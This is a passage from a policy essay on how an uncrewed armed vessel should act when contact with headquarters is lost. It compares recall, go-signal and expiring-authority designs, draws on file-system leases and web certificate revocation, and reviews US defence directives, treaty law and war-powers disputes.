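One mission can use both rules if its route is marked with a line, as the bombers' routes were. The vessel sails to the line unless it receives a recall signal. At the line it turns for home unless it receives a go signal, and once across it continues to its attack unless recalled. If a blackout covers the line, the vessel may abandon a mission that the leaders still want. If the blackout begins after the crossing, no recall signal can reach the vessel, and its orders can be out of date by as long as the rest of the journey takes.

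Designers can instead attach the rules to actions. The vessel may travel and observe while it hears nothing, but wherever it is, it may attack only with a fresh go signal. A blackout in mid-ocean then does no harm if the link returns in time, and a stale strike can happen only in the short gap between the go signal and the attack. The main remaining error is the wrongful abort. A lesser one is that a vessel that missed the news of a ceasefire would keep sailing towards the enemy's coast. It would not attack, but the other side would have no way of knowing that, as with the American bombers.

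Under expiring authority, silence has no effect until the current permission lapses, and then it ends the mission. Each renewal restarts the time limit. The one-day go signals in the 21-day example worked this way. The remaining errors are mostly wrongful aborts if the limit is short and mostly stale strikes if it is long.

A graded response becomes stronger as the silence lengthens. For example, the vessel might stay away from the target after three silent days and go home or disarm its weapon after ten. This suits a link with frequent blackouts, where three silent days are only weak evidence of what the leaders want. Staying away is a suitably mild response, and the vessel can resume the mission when a signal arrives. Disarming should be permanent, so that a forged go signal can't reverse it. The usual error is a delay, which becomes a wrongful abort if the target moves or the silence outlasts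 the longer limit.

### Leases

Computer scientists worked out the logic of expiring authority in the 1980s for a much less dangerous problem. Many computers kept local copies of files from a central server and needed to know when a copy was out of date. In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) proposed giving each computer a right that ends at a set time unless the server renews it.

In their example, a workstation fetches a program and receives a 10-second lease on it. For those 10 seconds the server promises not to let anyone change the program without the workstation's approval. If the workstation needs the program again after five seconds, it uses its own copy. After the lease runs out, it has to check with the server.

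When somebody wants to install a new version, the server sends every leaseholder a request to approve the change. Each computer that approves it discards its old copy. If a computer doesn't answer, the server waits for that computer's lease to expire and then makes the change. The request works like a recall signal, and the expiry covers the case in which the recall gets lost. While a change is pending, the server grants no new leases on that file, as headquarters would stop sending go signals once the leaders had decided on peace.

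Some earlier systems had used the two extremes. A prototype of the Andrew file system, built for a large network, checked with the server every time a user opened a file, which overloaded the server. The revised version relied on the server to notify computers when files changed. If the server couldn't reach a computer, it made the change anyway, and that computer could keep using an old version of the file. The designers limited the damage by making each computer check with the server every ten minutes.

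Leases need clocks that agree or at least run at nearly the same speed. A slow clock on the computer or a fast one on the server is dangerous because the computer may keep using a lease after it has ended on the server's clock. The opposite errors make leases end early. In a file system this only causes some extra traffic, but on the vessel a fast clock could cause a wrongful abort.

Gray and Cheriton also showed that the holder of a lease gets less time than the server grants. The usable time is the lease's length, minus the time the message takes to arrive and be processed, minus an allowance for disagreement between the clocks. Suppose leaders sign a 24-hour permission at nine in the morning, the vessel receives it at noon, and the allowance is five minutes. The permission lapses at 8:55 the next morning, three hours and five minutes before the next contact window at noon, so the vessel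 would turn back even if the link worked perfectly. To last from one window to the next, the permission would have to run for at least 27 hours and five minutes.

A clock that lost a second a day would be only 21 seconds behind after three weeks, so ordinary drift matters little. Tampering is more serious, and the guarantees of leases don't cover clock failure. If the vessel set its clock by satellite signals, an enemy who imitated them could turn the clock back and keep an old permission valid. One defence is to send each permission as a length of time and measure it on an internal timer that no radio signal can reset. Gray and Cheriton noted that leases can work this way if the drift has a known limit.

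Their advice on lease length does not apply to the vessel. They found that a 10-second lease cut the traffic needed to keep copies current to a tenth of what constant checking required, and that longer leases reduced it little further. But they assumed that failures were rare, and a computer whose lease expires can usually renew it in a fraction of a second. The vessel may have to wait a day for its next chance to renew, perhaps while an enemy is jamming it.

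### Web certificates

Browser makers have also had to decide what silence means, on a much larger scale and with attackers trying to exploit the choice. When a browser connects to a secure website, the site presents a certificate, a signed statement linking its name to a cryptographic key. Anyone who steals the key can impersonate the site until the certificate expires. The issuer can revoke the certificate early, but the browser has to learn of this by asking the issuer or checking a list of revoked certificates.

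If the browser gets no answer, it can reject the certificate, which engineers call "hard-fail", or accept it, which they call "soft-fail". Hard-fail resembles positive control, and soft-fail resembles continue-unless-recalled.

Browsers mostly chose soft-fail. Adam Langley, who worked on Google's Chrome browser, explained why in *No, don't enable revocation checking* (ImperialViolet, 2014). Status checks can fail for ordinary reasons. Hotel Wi-Fi, for example, often blocks the status servers until a guest logs in. If every browser used hard-fail, an attacker could also disable many websites by taking down one status server. A jammer could disable vessels under positive control in the same way.

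But soft-fail gave almost no protection against attackers with stolen keys. They usually have to intercept the victim's traffic to use a key, and an attacker who can do that can block the status check too. Langley had already compared soft-fail checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash" in ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012). A check that works 99% of the time is worthless if it fails during an attack. Planners would make the same mistake if they judged the vessel's recall signal by its success in peacetime trials.

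Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015), in *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI*, tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system and found that browsers often did not check whether a certificate had been revoked. Mobile browsers never checked. About 8% of the certificates that websites were presenting had been revoked.

Engineers also tried something close to strict positive control. Under a scheme called Must-Staple, a browser refuses a site unless the site supplies a recent signed confirmation that its certificate is still valid. Smith, Dickinson and Seamons reported in *Let's Revoke* that only 0.032% of live certificates used it. Software bugs slowed adoption, and site owners had reason to be cautious because a long attack on the certificate issuer's server could take their sites offline.

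The industry has increasingly turned to expiry instead. The CA/Browser Forum, a body of certificate issuers and browser makers, sets the industry's rules. Under its *Ballot SC063v4* (2023), issuers do not have to revoke very short-lived certificates. The limit for these was ten days at first and fell to seven days for certificates issued from 15 March 2026.

Members then voted to shorten ordinary certificates too, with 29 in favour, none against and five abstentions. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) argues that a certificate records what was true on the day of issue and becomes less reliable with age. Revocation also works only if several parties act in time, while a browser can enforce an expiry date by itself. The vessel's timer has the same advantage, since a jammer can't stop a permission from running out.

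The first version of the Forum's rules allowed certificates to last 60 months. The limit fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026 and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029, according to the schedule in Scott Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming*. Most certificates from Let's Encrypt, a large issuer of free certificates, already last only 90 days, and it will cut its maximum to 45 days by February 2028, according to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*. McPherrin (2026) announced in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* that website owners can also choose certificates that last 160 hours, just over six days.

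Web certificates still rely on revocation as well as expiry. Let's Encrypt still publishes lists of revoked certificates, although it turned off its online status service in August 2025, mainly because the service exposed which websites people visited (Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*). Firefox downloads a compressed list of all revoked certificates, about four million of them, and updates it every 12 hours. According to Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025), this takes about 300 kilobytes a day, while the list that Chrome uses covers about 1% of revocations. Because the list is already on the user's computer, Firefox can check a certificate even while an attacker is blocking the issuer. To hide a revocation, the attacker has to block the updates from the time of the revocation onwards, which is much harder.

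A website can usually renew its certificate automatically and retry soon if the attempt fails. An official would have to renew a military permission deliberately, because an automatic renewal would show only that headquarters was still transmitting, not that the official still wanted the attack.

### The 21-day voyage again

In the original example, the vessel last hears from headquarters at noon on day 13, eight and a quarter days before the attack. The table shows what happens under different versions of the designs.

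| Design | Ceasefire on day 15 | No ceasefire, attack still wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Line on day 18 | Turns back on day 18 | Wrongful abort |
| Line on day 13 | Stale strike | Attacks |
| Go signal needed to attack | Reaches the coast but doesn't attack | Wrongful abort, unless the jamming ends in time |
| Three-day authority | Turns back on day 16 | Wrongful abort |
| Ten-day authority | Stale strike | Attacks |

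Two designs appear twice because their results depend on their settings. A line on day 13 lets the vessel collect its go signal before the jamming starts, but that signal is more than eight days old by the time of the attack. Expiring authority works the same way if the permission lasts longer than that gap, because it is still in force when the vessel reaches the depot.

Of these designs, requiring a go signal to attack best tolerates jamming that ends early. If the link returned on day 19 and the leaders still wanted the attack, the vessel would be close enough to carry it out on time. With a three-day authority, it would have turned back on day 16.

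The model of 1,000 voyages gives a broader comparison. It uses the same patchy and blackout links and the same daily chance that the leaders change their minds. If they do, headquarters now also sends a recall signal at every remaining window, whichever design the vessel follows.

| Failures per 1,000 voyages | Patchy link: wrongful aborts | Patchy link: stale strikes | Blackout link: wrongful aborts | Blackout link: stale strikes |
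|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line at noon on day 14 | 45 | 1.3 | 0 | 6 |
| Line at noon on day 18 | 45 | 1.3 | 135 | 1 |
| Go signal for the attack at noon on day 21 | 45 | 1.1 | 135 | 1 |
| Three-day authority | 2 | 1.4 | 135 | 1 |

On the patchy link, all four do far better than strict positive control, which lost 593 wanted missions. The 45 wrongful aborts in the first three rows happen because the vessel has only one chance to receive its go signal. If it reached the line two days early and listened at noon on three days, random signal loss would end a wanted mission on only about one voyage in 9,000.

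The three-day authority improves on its earlier version, the three-miss allowance, because headquarters now sends a recall signal as well as withholding renewals. Stale strikes fall from 10 to 1.4 per 1,000 voyages on the patchy link and from 9 to 1 on the blackout link. The recall stops the vessel quickly if the link works, and otherwise the permission runs out. Gray and Cheriton's server combines recall and expiry in the same way.

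No mixture of the two rules solves the week-long blackout. Every design that prevents most of the stale strikes loses the same 135 wanted missions as strict positive control. The line on day 14 avoids those losses but allows as many stale strikes as continue-unless-recalled. During the blackout the vessel has the same information whether the leaders want peace or the attack, so it must do the same thing in both cases. Mixtures can avoid losing missions to blackouts that end before the decision. If jamming covered only days 8 to 12, strict positive control would turn the vessel back on day 8, and a three-day authority would turn it back on day 10. A vessel with a line on day 18 would continue and receive its go signal at the line.

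Leases also suggest a way to time a ceasefire. Suppose the vessel could attack on any day and each renewal gave it permission for three days. When the leaders sign on the morning of day 15, headquarters doesn't know that the vessel missed its renewal at noon on day 14, so it has to assume that the permission lasts until noon on day 17. The leaders could agree to start the ceasefire shortly after that, just as the server delays a change until the last lease has expired. This would mean two more days of war, which might not be worth it if the fighting is heavy. They could instead stop all other fighting at once and tell the other side that the vessel might still attack.

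### Objections to a time limit

One objection is that the target may be within reach only briefly. A ship might leave port for an hour, and a vessel that had to wait until noon for a go signal would miss it. If planners can predict the hour, they can send the go signal in advance and limit it to that hour. If they can't, they can give the vessel a permission that lasts several days, and the time-limit formula can help them decide whether the target is worth the added risk of a stale strike. There is no good answer if a fleeting target appears when the link is jammed and the last permission has run out. The vessel then has to miss the target or attack without knowing whether the leaders still want it to.

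Turning back may also reveal the vessel, because it has to cross the same waters again. An enemy that sees it may guess where it was going and look for others. Placing the line outside the enemy's patrol area largely solves this, since few people are watching where the vessel turns round, but it also means the go signal is older by the time of the attack. A vessel that needs a go signal only to attack cannot turn back so early, because it may already be close to shore. It can stay still and listen without transmitting, but this uses fuel and keeps it in dangerous waters longer. If a ceasefire has begun, being discovered on the way home would cause less trouble than being discovered on the approach.

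An enemy that learns the time limit knows how long it has to jam. If the vessel's authority lasts three days and it listens once a day at noon, the enemy can end the mission by blocking three windows in a row. If the vessel accepts only a go signal sent at noon on day 21, the enemy needs to block only that window, just as the web attacker had to block the status check only during the attack. Letting the vessel collect its permission over several days would force the enemy to jam for longer, but the permission could then be older when the vessel used it.

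Headquarters can also keep the limit secret and vary it between voyages. Suppose it picks a whole number of days from three to ten at random before each departure. An enemy that jams for five days would stop only three vessels in eight on average, and would need to jam for ten days to be sure of stopping them all. Headquarters knows each vessel's limit, so it still knows when each permission ends. However, some vessels would carry orders up to ten days old, which leaders may not accept near a ceasefire.

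More contact windows, at times the enemy doesn't know, would help without making the orders older. An enemy that knows about a daily noon window can jam for a few minutes a day. If the vessel might be listening at any hour, the enemy has to jam around the clock and accept the drawbacks of jamming for all that time. Langley, in the 2012 post on ImperialViolet, saw the same advantage in sending browsers a list of revoked certificates in advance. However, a vessel that must surface or raise an antenna to listen is easier to see each time it does so. Extra windows also wouldn't help against an enemy prepared to jam continuously.

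## What do present rules require when contact is lost?

Existing rules give planners little guidance on choosing between these designs. The main American policy on autonomous weapons and the main treaty on how to conduct attacks both limit what a machine can do on its own, but neither expressly requires a periodic go signal or a working recall link. Both focus on whether the target is the right one, but a strike can hit the right target even when the order behind it is out of date.

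### Three kinds of weapon

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, took effect on 25 January 2023 and covers armed vessels, aircraft and vehicles, with or without crews. Its categories depend mostly on who selects the target. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon designed to let operators stop an attack. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, either individually or as a specific group, such as one particular flotilla.

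The vessel in the 21-day example seems to be semi-autonomous, even though it crosses an ocean by itself, because people selected the depot before it sailed. The definition allows a semi-autonomous weapon to decide when to fire, and it doesn't cover navigation. The same vessel could be in another category on a different mission.

| What the vessel may attack | Category | Needs senior approval? | Rule for a blackout |
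|---|---|---|---|
| The depot, selected before sailing | Semi-autonomous | No | May not choose other targets |
| Any enemy tanker it finds in a given area | Autonomous | Yes, before development and before fielding | None |
| Boats that attack it | Operator-supervised | No | None |

The last row is new. In *Noteworthy*, a commentary on the directive, Scharre (2023) pointed out that the department can now put a supervised defensive weapon on an uncrewed vessel without special approval. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, said that people previously had to be near such a weapon, where they could shut it down by hand. With nobody aboard, supervision depends on the link. A vessel that turned for home under positive control on day 14 might still fire at a patrol boat that came too close after the ceasefire, and the directive does not require the weapon to be switched off when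 the link fails. A rule for lost contact therefore has to cover the vessel's defences as well as its mission.

### The old rule on lost communications

The 2012 version of the Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons explicitly required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if communications failed, they would attack only targets that an authorised person had already selected. The 2023 version omits that requirement, but its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon has much the same effect. A weapon that could choose new targets after losing contact would not count as semi-autonomous and would normally need senior approval.

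In either version, losing contact freezes the list of targets but does not cancel the attack. The depot was on the list when the vessel sailed, so the old rule would have allowed the outdated strike on day 21. That rule stops a machine from choosing new targets without contact, but leaves open whether it should continue its mission.

### The time limit

The closest thing to a rule for lost contact is a clause requiring weapons, including semi-autonomous ones, to finish engagements within the time and area their commanders intended. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing.

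Suppose the vessel's orders allow it to attack until midnight on day 21, and a storm delays it until day 22. If the link works, it can ask for more time. In a blackout, it has to give up the attack. Here the clause works like an expiring authority whose length the commander sets. But if the vessel reaches the depot on schedule, the clause doesn't stop it from attacking during a blackout, because losing contact does not by itself make a weapon unable to finish on time. Permission for 21 days satisfies the clause just as permission for one day does.

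Scharre noted that the limit on area was new in 2023, and concluded that the department cannot field autonomous weapons "unbounded in time and geography". That rules out a vessel that roams the sea until it finds something to attack. The rule sets no maximum, though, so a commander could allow a mission to last a month and cover an entire sea.

The directive also doesn't define "engagement", and a lawyer could argue that one begins only when the vessel starts its final approach, which would leave three weeks of sailing outside the time limit. It is also unclear whether the clause means the commander's intentions at launch or at the moment of attack. The clause refers to commanders and operators, not to the political authority above them, and the directive doesn't cover Congress's power to end hostilities, including under the War Powers Resolution.

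### Does the department have to be able to recall a weapon?

Under "Governable", one of the directive's five ethical principles for artificial intelligence, the department must be able to disengage or deactivate deployed systems "that demonstrate unintended behavior". This is the closest the directive comes to requiring a recall signal, but a vessel carrying out outdated orders is behaving as its designers intended. The principle also covers detecting and avoiding unintended consequences, and a broken ceasefire would be one, so someone could argue that the vessel needs a recall link. But the principle sets no standard for how often the link must work or what should happen when it doesn't.

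The directive also counts jamming and degraded communications as causes of failure, and it requires the armed services to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. The glossary defines this as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives, not as "never engaging targets". A service could cite this passage against strict positive control, which abandons some missions that are still wanted.

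It is unclear whether a stale strike counts as an unintended engagement. The term means force against people or objects that commanders or operators "did not intend to be the targets", and they did intend to hit the depot when the vessel sailed. Human Rights Watch (2023), reviewing the new version, reported that a defence official explained the definition as covering anything a weapon attacked that it "wasn't designed" to attack. By that explanation, a stale strike on the depot is not a failure, so testers would have no duty to measure how often one might happen. If the definition instead depends on the commander's intentions at the moment of attack, the strike is a serious failure. One added sentence in the definition could settle the question.

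### What reviewers and Congress can check

For an autonomous weapon outside the exempt categories, three senior officials must approve the design before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. They check, among other things, that the design respects the limits on time and area. They could make a rule for lost contact a condition of approval, but the directive doesn't require this, and the depot vessel would probably never come to them for review.

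A weapon needs a new review if the department substantially changes its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures. The length of its permission isn't on that list, so a unit could extend the permission without clearly triggering a review. But commanders must use weapons in line with their approval and testing, so the extension would violate the directive if the original approval set a shorter limit.

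The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), Congress now requires the department to report such waivers, notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, and report annually until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. These requirements let Congress find out what rule a vessel follows, if members think to ask and the weapon is not classed as semi-autonomous.

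### The president's memorandum of June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The department does not appear to have published an update by early December 2026. It may have made one without announcing it, and the congressional committees might know of a change before the public does. The 2023 text therefore remains the best public guide.

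The memorandum requires designers to make military AI controllable, and defines controllability as the ability "to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system and take corrective action". On a strict reading, nobody has that ability over a vessel in a blackout, whichever rule it follows. Under positive control, headquarters can at least work out when the vessel will turn back. On a looser reading, the system must be controllable only while its link works. If the update adopted the strict reading, a vessel that could attack after days without contact would be hard to bring into compliance. Adopting the looser reading would change very little.

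Another of its demands favours the opposite rule. The government must ensure that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, or disable or degrade it. A satellite company could do that to the depot vessel by switching off its link, but only if the vessel were under positive control.

The government could write a ban on shut-offs into its contracts. It could also terminate the contracts of companies that repeatedly ignore the policy, as the memorandum directs, but this would come too late for a vessel that had already turned back. A contract also would not prevent enemy jamming or an accident like the worldwide Starlink outage of August 2025. The demand is probably aimed mainly at suppliers and tampering. Taken literally, it also counts against any design that an enemy can stop by jamming, but no weapon could pass that test, since an enemy can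 also sink the vessel. Buying a second link from another company would reduce a supplier's power without changing the vessel's rule for lost contact.

### A new command for uncrewed forces

A planned Autonomous Warfare Command could eventually help set a common rule. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed it on 30 September 2026 to bring the military's scattered drone programmes together. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon plans to send its choice of commander to the president by 7 January 2027 and wants the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027.

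The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes the command as still a concept. The president can create it under existing law, but must notify Congress within 60 days, and the Senate would have to confirm its commander. The special budget and buying powers that Hegseth wants may need new legislation.

The milestones Vincent described cover staffing, talks with Congress and guidance to the armed forces, and she mentions no work on orders for lost contact. A single command could give every service's vessels the same default, which would reduce the risk when a vessel passes from one fleet to another. But it could also add another headquarters that a recall signal has to pass through, and the order that failed to reach the USS *Liberty* in 1967 already had to pass through too many.

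### The duty to call off an attack

Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The protocol covers attacks from the sea on targets on land, including the depot. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, although it accepts a general duty to take feasible precautions to protect civilians.

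Suppose that on day 16 the enemy hands the depot to a relief agency, which uses the fuel to run hospital generators. Headquarters sees this in satellite pictures and knows that the attack has become unlawful, but it cannot tell the vessel to stop because the vessel is in a communications blackout. Lawyers disagree about whether the duty to cancel means that the attacker should have kept a working recall link.

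One side reads the duty as applying only to people who learn the facts and can still act. On this reading, headquarters must send the recall signal and keep trying, but it doesn't break the law if jamming blocks the signal. The Red Cross's study of customary law, the unwritten rules that bind all states, supports this reading because it describes the duty as doing "everything feasible" to cancel an attack. Long practice also supports it, since nobody can recall an artillery shell and few lawyers think that this alone makes shells unlawful.

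The other side replies that a duty to cancel means little if a state can send out a weapon that nobody can stop for weeks. The comparison with a shell is weak because little can become apparent during a shell's short flight. The same article also requires attackers to take all feasible precautions when they choose their weapons and methods. Sending a vessel with a better link or a shorter permission might count as such a precaution if the commander had that option.

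The text supports the first side on the narrow question, since it does not require a link. But the second side has a good argument about long missions, because attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and a check made before sailing is poor evidence three weeks later. Planners could meet this duty without a recall link if the vessel could examine the target itself before firing and abort if anything looked wrong. That might be enough for a naval fuel depot, which rarely changes its purpose, but it would be much less convincing for a warehouse, or for a bridge that refugees had started to use.

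None of this reliably prevents a stale strike. A naval depot doesn't become a civilian building when a ceasefire begins. Under the protocol, whether something is a lawful target depends on the military advantage of destroying it "in the circumstances ruling at the time", so a lawyer might argue that a ceasefire removes the advantage. But ceasefires often collapse, and the enemy could use the fuel if fighting resumed.

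### Two older rules about being out of touch

The 1907 Hague Regulations on land warfare already allow for forces that might not hear about a truce. They require governments to notify troops of an armistice officially and in good time, and fighting stops on notification or on an agreed date. Negotiators can therefore choose a date late enough for the news to arrive, much as headquarters could delay a ceasefire until the vessel's last permission had run out. If one side seriously violates the armistice, the other may denounce it and, in urgent cases, resume fighting at once. A strike carried out on outdated orders could give the opposing government that right, or at least a pretext.

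The same conference adopted a much stricter rule in a convention on naval mines, which bans drifting contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour of the person who laid them losing control of them. In effect this is an expiring authority of one hour, and it ends without any message to the mine. The rule doesn't cover the vessel, which steers itself and has one target, whereas a drifting mine can blow up any ship that touches it. But it does show that states have been willing to limit how long a weapon may stay dangerous after its owner loses control.

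### Proposed limits on time and area

The Red Cross's May 2021 position on autonomous weapons called for a ban on unpredictable ones and those that target people, and for restrictions on the rest. These included limits on how long a weapon operates, over what area and on what scale, along with human supervision and "timely intervention and deactivation". The 2023 report of the UN expert group on these weapons also listed limits on duration, area and scale, as steps that states should take when necessary, but neither document gave a limit in days.

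A requirement for supervision and timely deactivation would do more to address lost contact than a general limit on duration. No one can supervise or deactivate a vessel through a jammed link, so the only way to guarantee that it stops is to have it stop by itself. A state that took the Red Cross's requirement seriously for a three-week mission would probably have to adopt positive control or a short expiring authority, and accept the wrongful aborts that either would cause.

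A limit on duration might achieve much less, depending on when the clock starts. If the clock runs only while the vessel may search for and attack targets, the vessel could sail for 20 days without contact and then lawfully carry out a one-hour attack under outdated orders. To prevent this, the clock would have to start at the last authenticated message.

Even a well-drafted limit might not apply to the depot mission. Campaigners generally define autonomous weapons much as the American directive does. *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), issued by Human Rights Watch with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, defines them as weapons that select and attack targets using sensor data instead of human input. A vessel sent to one depot that people had chosen could fall outside that definition, however long it had been out of contact.

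The three organisations wanted governments to start a one-year negotiation at the November 2026 review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which the UN talks take place. The expert group had given the conference a final report with "elements for an instrument". Midway through the week, 98 states supported a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the convention's members decide by consensus, and Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations.

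The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that the expert group will spend two years developing an instrument and will recommend whether to make it a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement, although the secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity and urged governments to act on an October resolution of a UN General Assembly committee, in which 163 states had called for negotiations. Under the new timetable, the convention is unlikely to produce a binding limit on duration or area before late 2028.

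## Which rule keeps political leaders in charge?

Neither American policy nor treaty law chooses between the two rules, so a government has to decide which one better keeps its leaders in control of a vessel already at sea. Leaders want force to stop when they no longer want it, and they want their orders carried out even when somebody along the way disagrees. Positive control is better at the first and continue-unless-recalled at the second.

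Suppose an American president sends the vessel out on 10 January. A new president takes office on 20 January, day 11 of the voyage, and the attack is due on the evening of 30 January. Under positive control, the mission stops if the new president does nothing, even if she has never heard of it, as long as nobody sends go signals on her behalf. Under continue-unless-recalled, she can stop it only if she knows the vessel exists, holds the codes for a recall signal and has a link that reaches the vessel. The leaders who cancelled or reduced strikes in 2019 and 2025 knew about the operation and could reach people in touch with the forces. A president whose handover briefing left out one uncrewed vessel would have no reason to try to recall it.

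The advantage reverses if the new president wants the depot destroyed and an officer at the transmitter doesn't. Under positive control, the officer can let noon pass without sending the go signal and blame the equipment. A satellite company could do much the same by withholding service, as SpaceX did near Crimea in 2022. The June 2026 presidential memorandum tries to prevent suppliers from doing this. Under continue-unless-recalled, the officer would have to send an unauthorized recall signal, which would leave a record.

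| What the leaders want | How an officer could obstruct them under positive control | How an officer could obstruct them under continue-unless-recalled |
|---|---|---|
| The attack | Fail to send a go signal | Send a recall signal without permission |
| To stop | Send a go signal without permission | Fail to send the recall signal |

Under either rule, officers can disobey in one way simply by doing nothing, which is easier to excuse and harder to prove than active disobedience. A government that worries about officers who want to fight on should prefer positive control, while one that worries about officers quietly abandoning a mission it ordered has a reason to prefer continue-unless-recalled.

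### Assertive and delegative control

In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), his book on civilian control of nuclear weapons, Peter Feaver drew a distinction that seems to match the two rules. Under *assertive* control, civilian leaders tightly restrict what officers can do with the weapons, while under *delegative* control they leave officers more freedom. A code lock that opens only with the president's permission is assertive. Eisenhower's advance permission to a few commanders was delegative. Assertive measures mostly protect the "never" half of the always/never dilemma, and delegative measures mostly protect the "always" half.

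The choice between positive control and continue-unless-recalled corresponds poorly to Feaver's distinction between assertive and delegative control, despite the resemblance. A president who personally picks the depot, the route and the hour, then launches the vessel under continue-unless-recalled, has delegated no decision to any officer. A president who lets a duty officer send the go signal each noon has delegated the decision to continue, even though the vessel is under positive control. Feaver's distinction concerns how much power civilians give to soldiers, while the rule for silence mainly affects how much power the leaders on day 1 have over the leaders on day 21.

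In *Command and Control in Emerging Nuclear Nations* (1992), Feaver also suggested why some governments delegate control of their weapons and others keep it tight. Governments that expect to lose their weapons in a sudden attack have reason to delegate, while those with unstable relations with their own armed forces have reason to keep tight control. The first reason gives little support for delegation in the depot mission, since nobody has to launch the vessel within minutes. The second reason's strength varies by country, and a government that has recently survived a coup attempt should weigh it heavily.

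### Renewals that nobody refuses

The case for positive control assumes that each go signal reflects a decision to continue. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 provides a long-running test of that assumption in American law. Under the Act, a national emergency, which gives the president extra legal powers, ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it and sends the notice to Congress. The vessel's permission similarly lapses if no go signal arrives.

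President Carter declared an emergency on 14 November 1979, ten days after Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran. The hostages came home in January 1981, but every president since Carter has renewed the emergency, which supports legal orders about Iranian assets. Dozens of other emergencies continue in the same way. The National Emergencies Act also tells each house of Congress to meet every six months to consider ending them, but for decades Congress ignored this requirement.

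Some of these renewals may have followed serious thought. But renewing an emergency takes only a brief notice, while letting one lapse could undo sanctions, and someone would have to answer for that. The office that renews the powers also uses them. A daily go signal could become a similar formality if the commander who planned the mission also signed the renewals.

### Sixty days, with exceptions

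Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, Congress decides whether to renew a president's authority to use force. CBS News' *As Iran war nears key 60-day deadline, Congress and Trump face choices* sets out the steps. A president who sends forces into hostilities must tell Congress within 48 hours, which starts a 60-day clock. When it runs out, the president must stop using force unless Congress has declared war or authorised the fighting, so the war is supposed to end if Congress does nothing. The president can take another 30 days, but only to withdraw forces safely.

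Presidents have usually argued that the War Powers Resolution's 60-day deadline did not apply. According to CBS News' *Trump tells Congress "hostilities" with Iran have "terminated"* (2026), the Clinton administration said that its operations in Somalia were not "sustained" hostilities. The administration later continued bombing Kosovo past the deadline, arguing that Congress had authorised the campaign by funding it. But under the resolution, a budget does not count as an authorisation, as NDTV's *Why 60-day War Powers Resolution Deadline Doesn't Constrain Presidents* (2026) pointed out.

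In 2011 American forces joined an air campaign against Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya. The War Powers Resolution's 60-day deadline for congressional authorization passed on 20 May, but the strikes continued, some by drones. In June Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, told senators that the operation fell short of "hostilities" because the mission, the danger to American forces, the risk of escalation and the weapons used were all limited. The New York Times reported that senior lawyers at the Justice Department and the Pentagon had disagreed, and that President Obama had sided with the lawyers who thought the operation could continue.

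The Trump administration went further in 2025, when American forces began attacking boats that it accused of carrying drugs. The first strike was on 2 September, and Trump sent Congress a letter two days later, which started the law's 60-day limit, according to Defense One (2025). Shortly before the 60 days ran out, T. Elliot Gaiser, who headed the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, told a few lawmakers that the strikes did not meet the law's definition of hostilities. He was drawing on a classified opinion, according to a CNN report carried by KVIA. In the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration argues Caribbean strikes do not meet requirements*, a senior official said the law "has been understood to apply to placing U.S. servicemembers in harm's way". Unmanned aircraft carried out most of the strikes, launched from ships too far away for the boats' crews to hit back.

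If that argument is right, the clock might never start for an uncrewed vessel, because no American sailors would be in danger at the scene. The longer a machine can operate far from its owners, the less the law would restrain its use. The administration would have more trouble applying the argument to the depot than to the boats, because the enemy is a state that could retaliate against American forces elsewhere. Striking the depot would also fail at least one of Koh's tests, since attacking another country's navy could easily escalate. The argument came from lawyers who advise the president on whether the deadline binds him, and no court has ruled on it.

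### The clock in the war with Iran

The 2026 war with Iran tested the deadline on a much larger scale. The United States began strikes on 28 February and notified Congress on 2 March, so the 60 days ended on 1 May. On that day Trump wrote to congressional leaders that there had been no exchange of fire since 7 April, the date of a ceasefire, and that the hostilities had "terminated".

American ships were still blockading Iran's ports, and on 19 April US forces had fired on an Iranian-flagged ship to disable its engine. Anderson (2026) explained in *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days* that these facts mattered because the law covers clearly imminent fighting as well as fighting itself, and the executive branch had long read this to include a serious risk of hostile fire. Earlier presidents, including Biden in Iraq and Syria, had also treated rounds of fighting as separate events,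 each with its own clock. But they generally did so when they could plausibly say they expected no further round, while Trump was threatening to resume the strikes. Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* (2026) also rejected Trump's argument.

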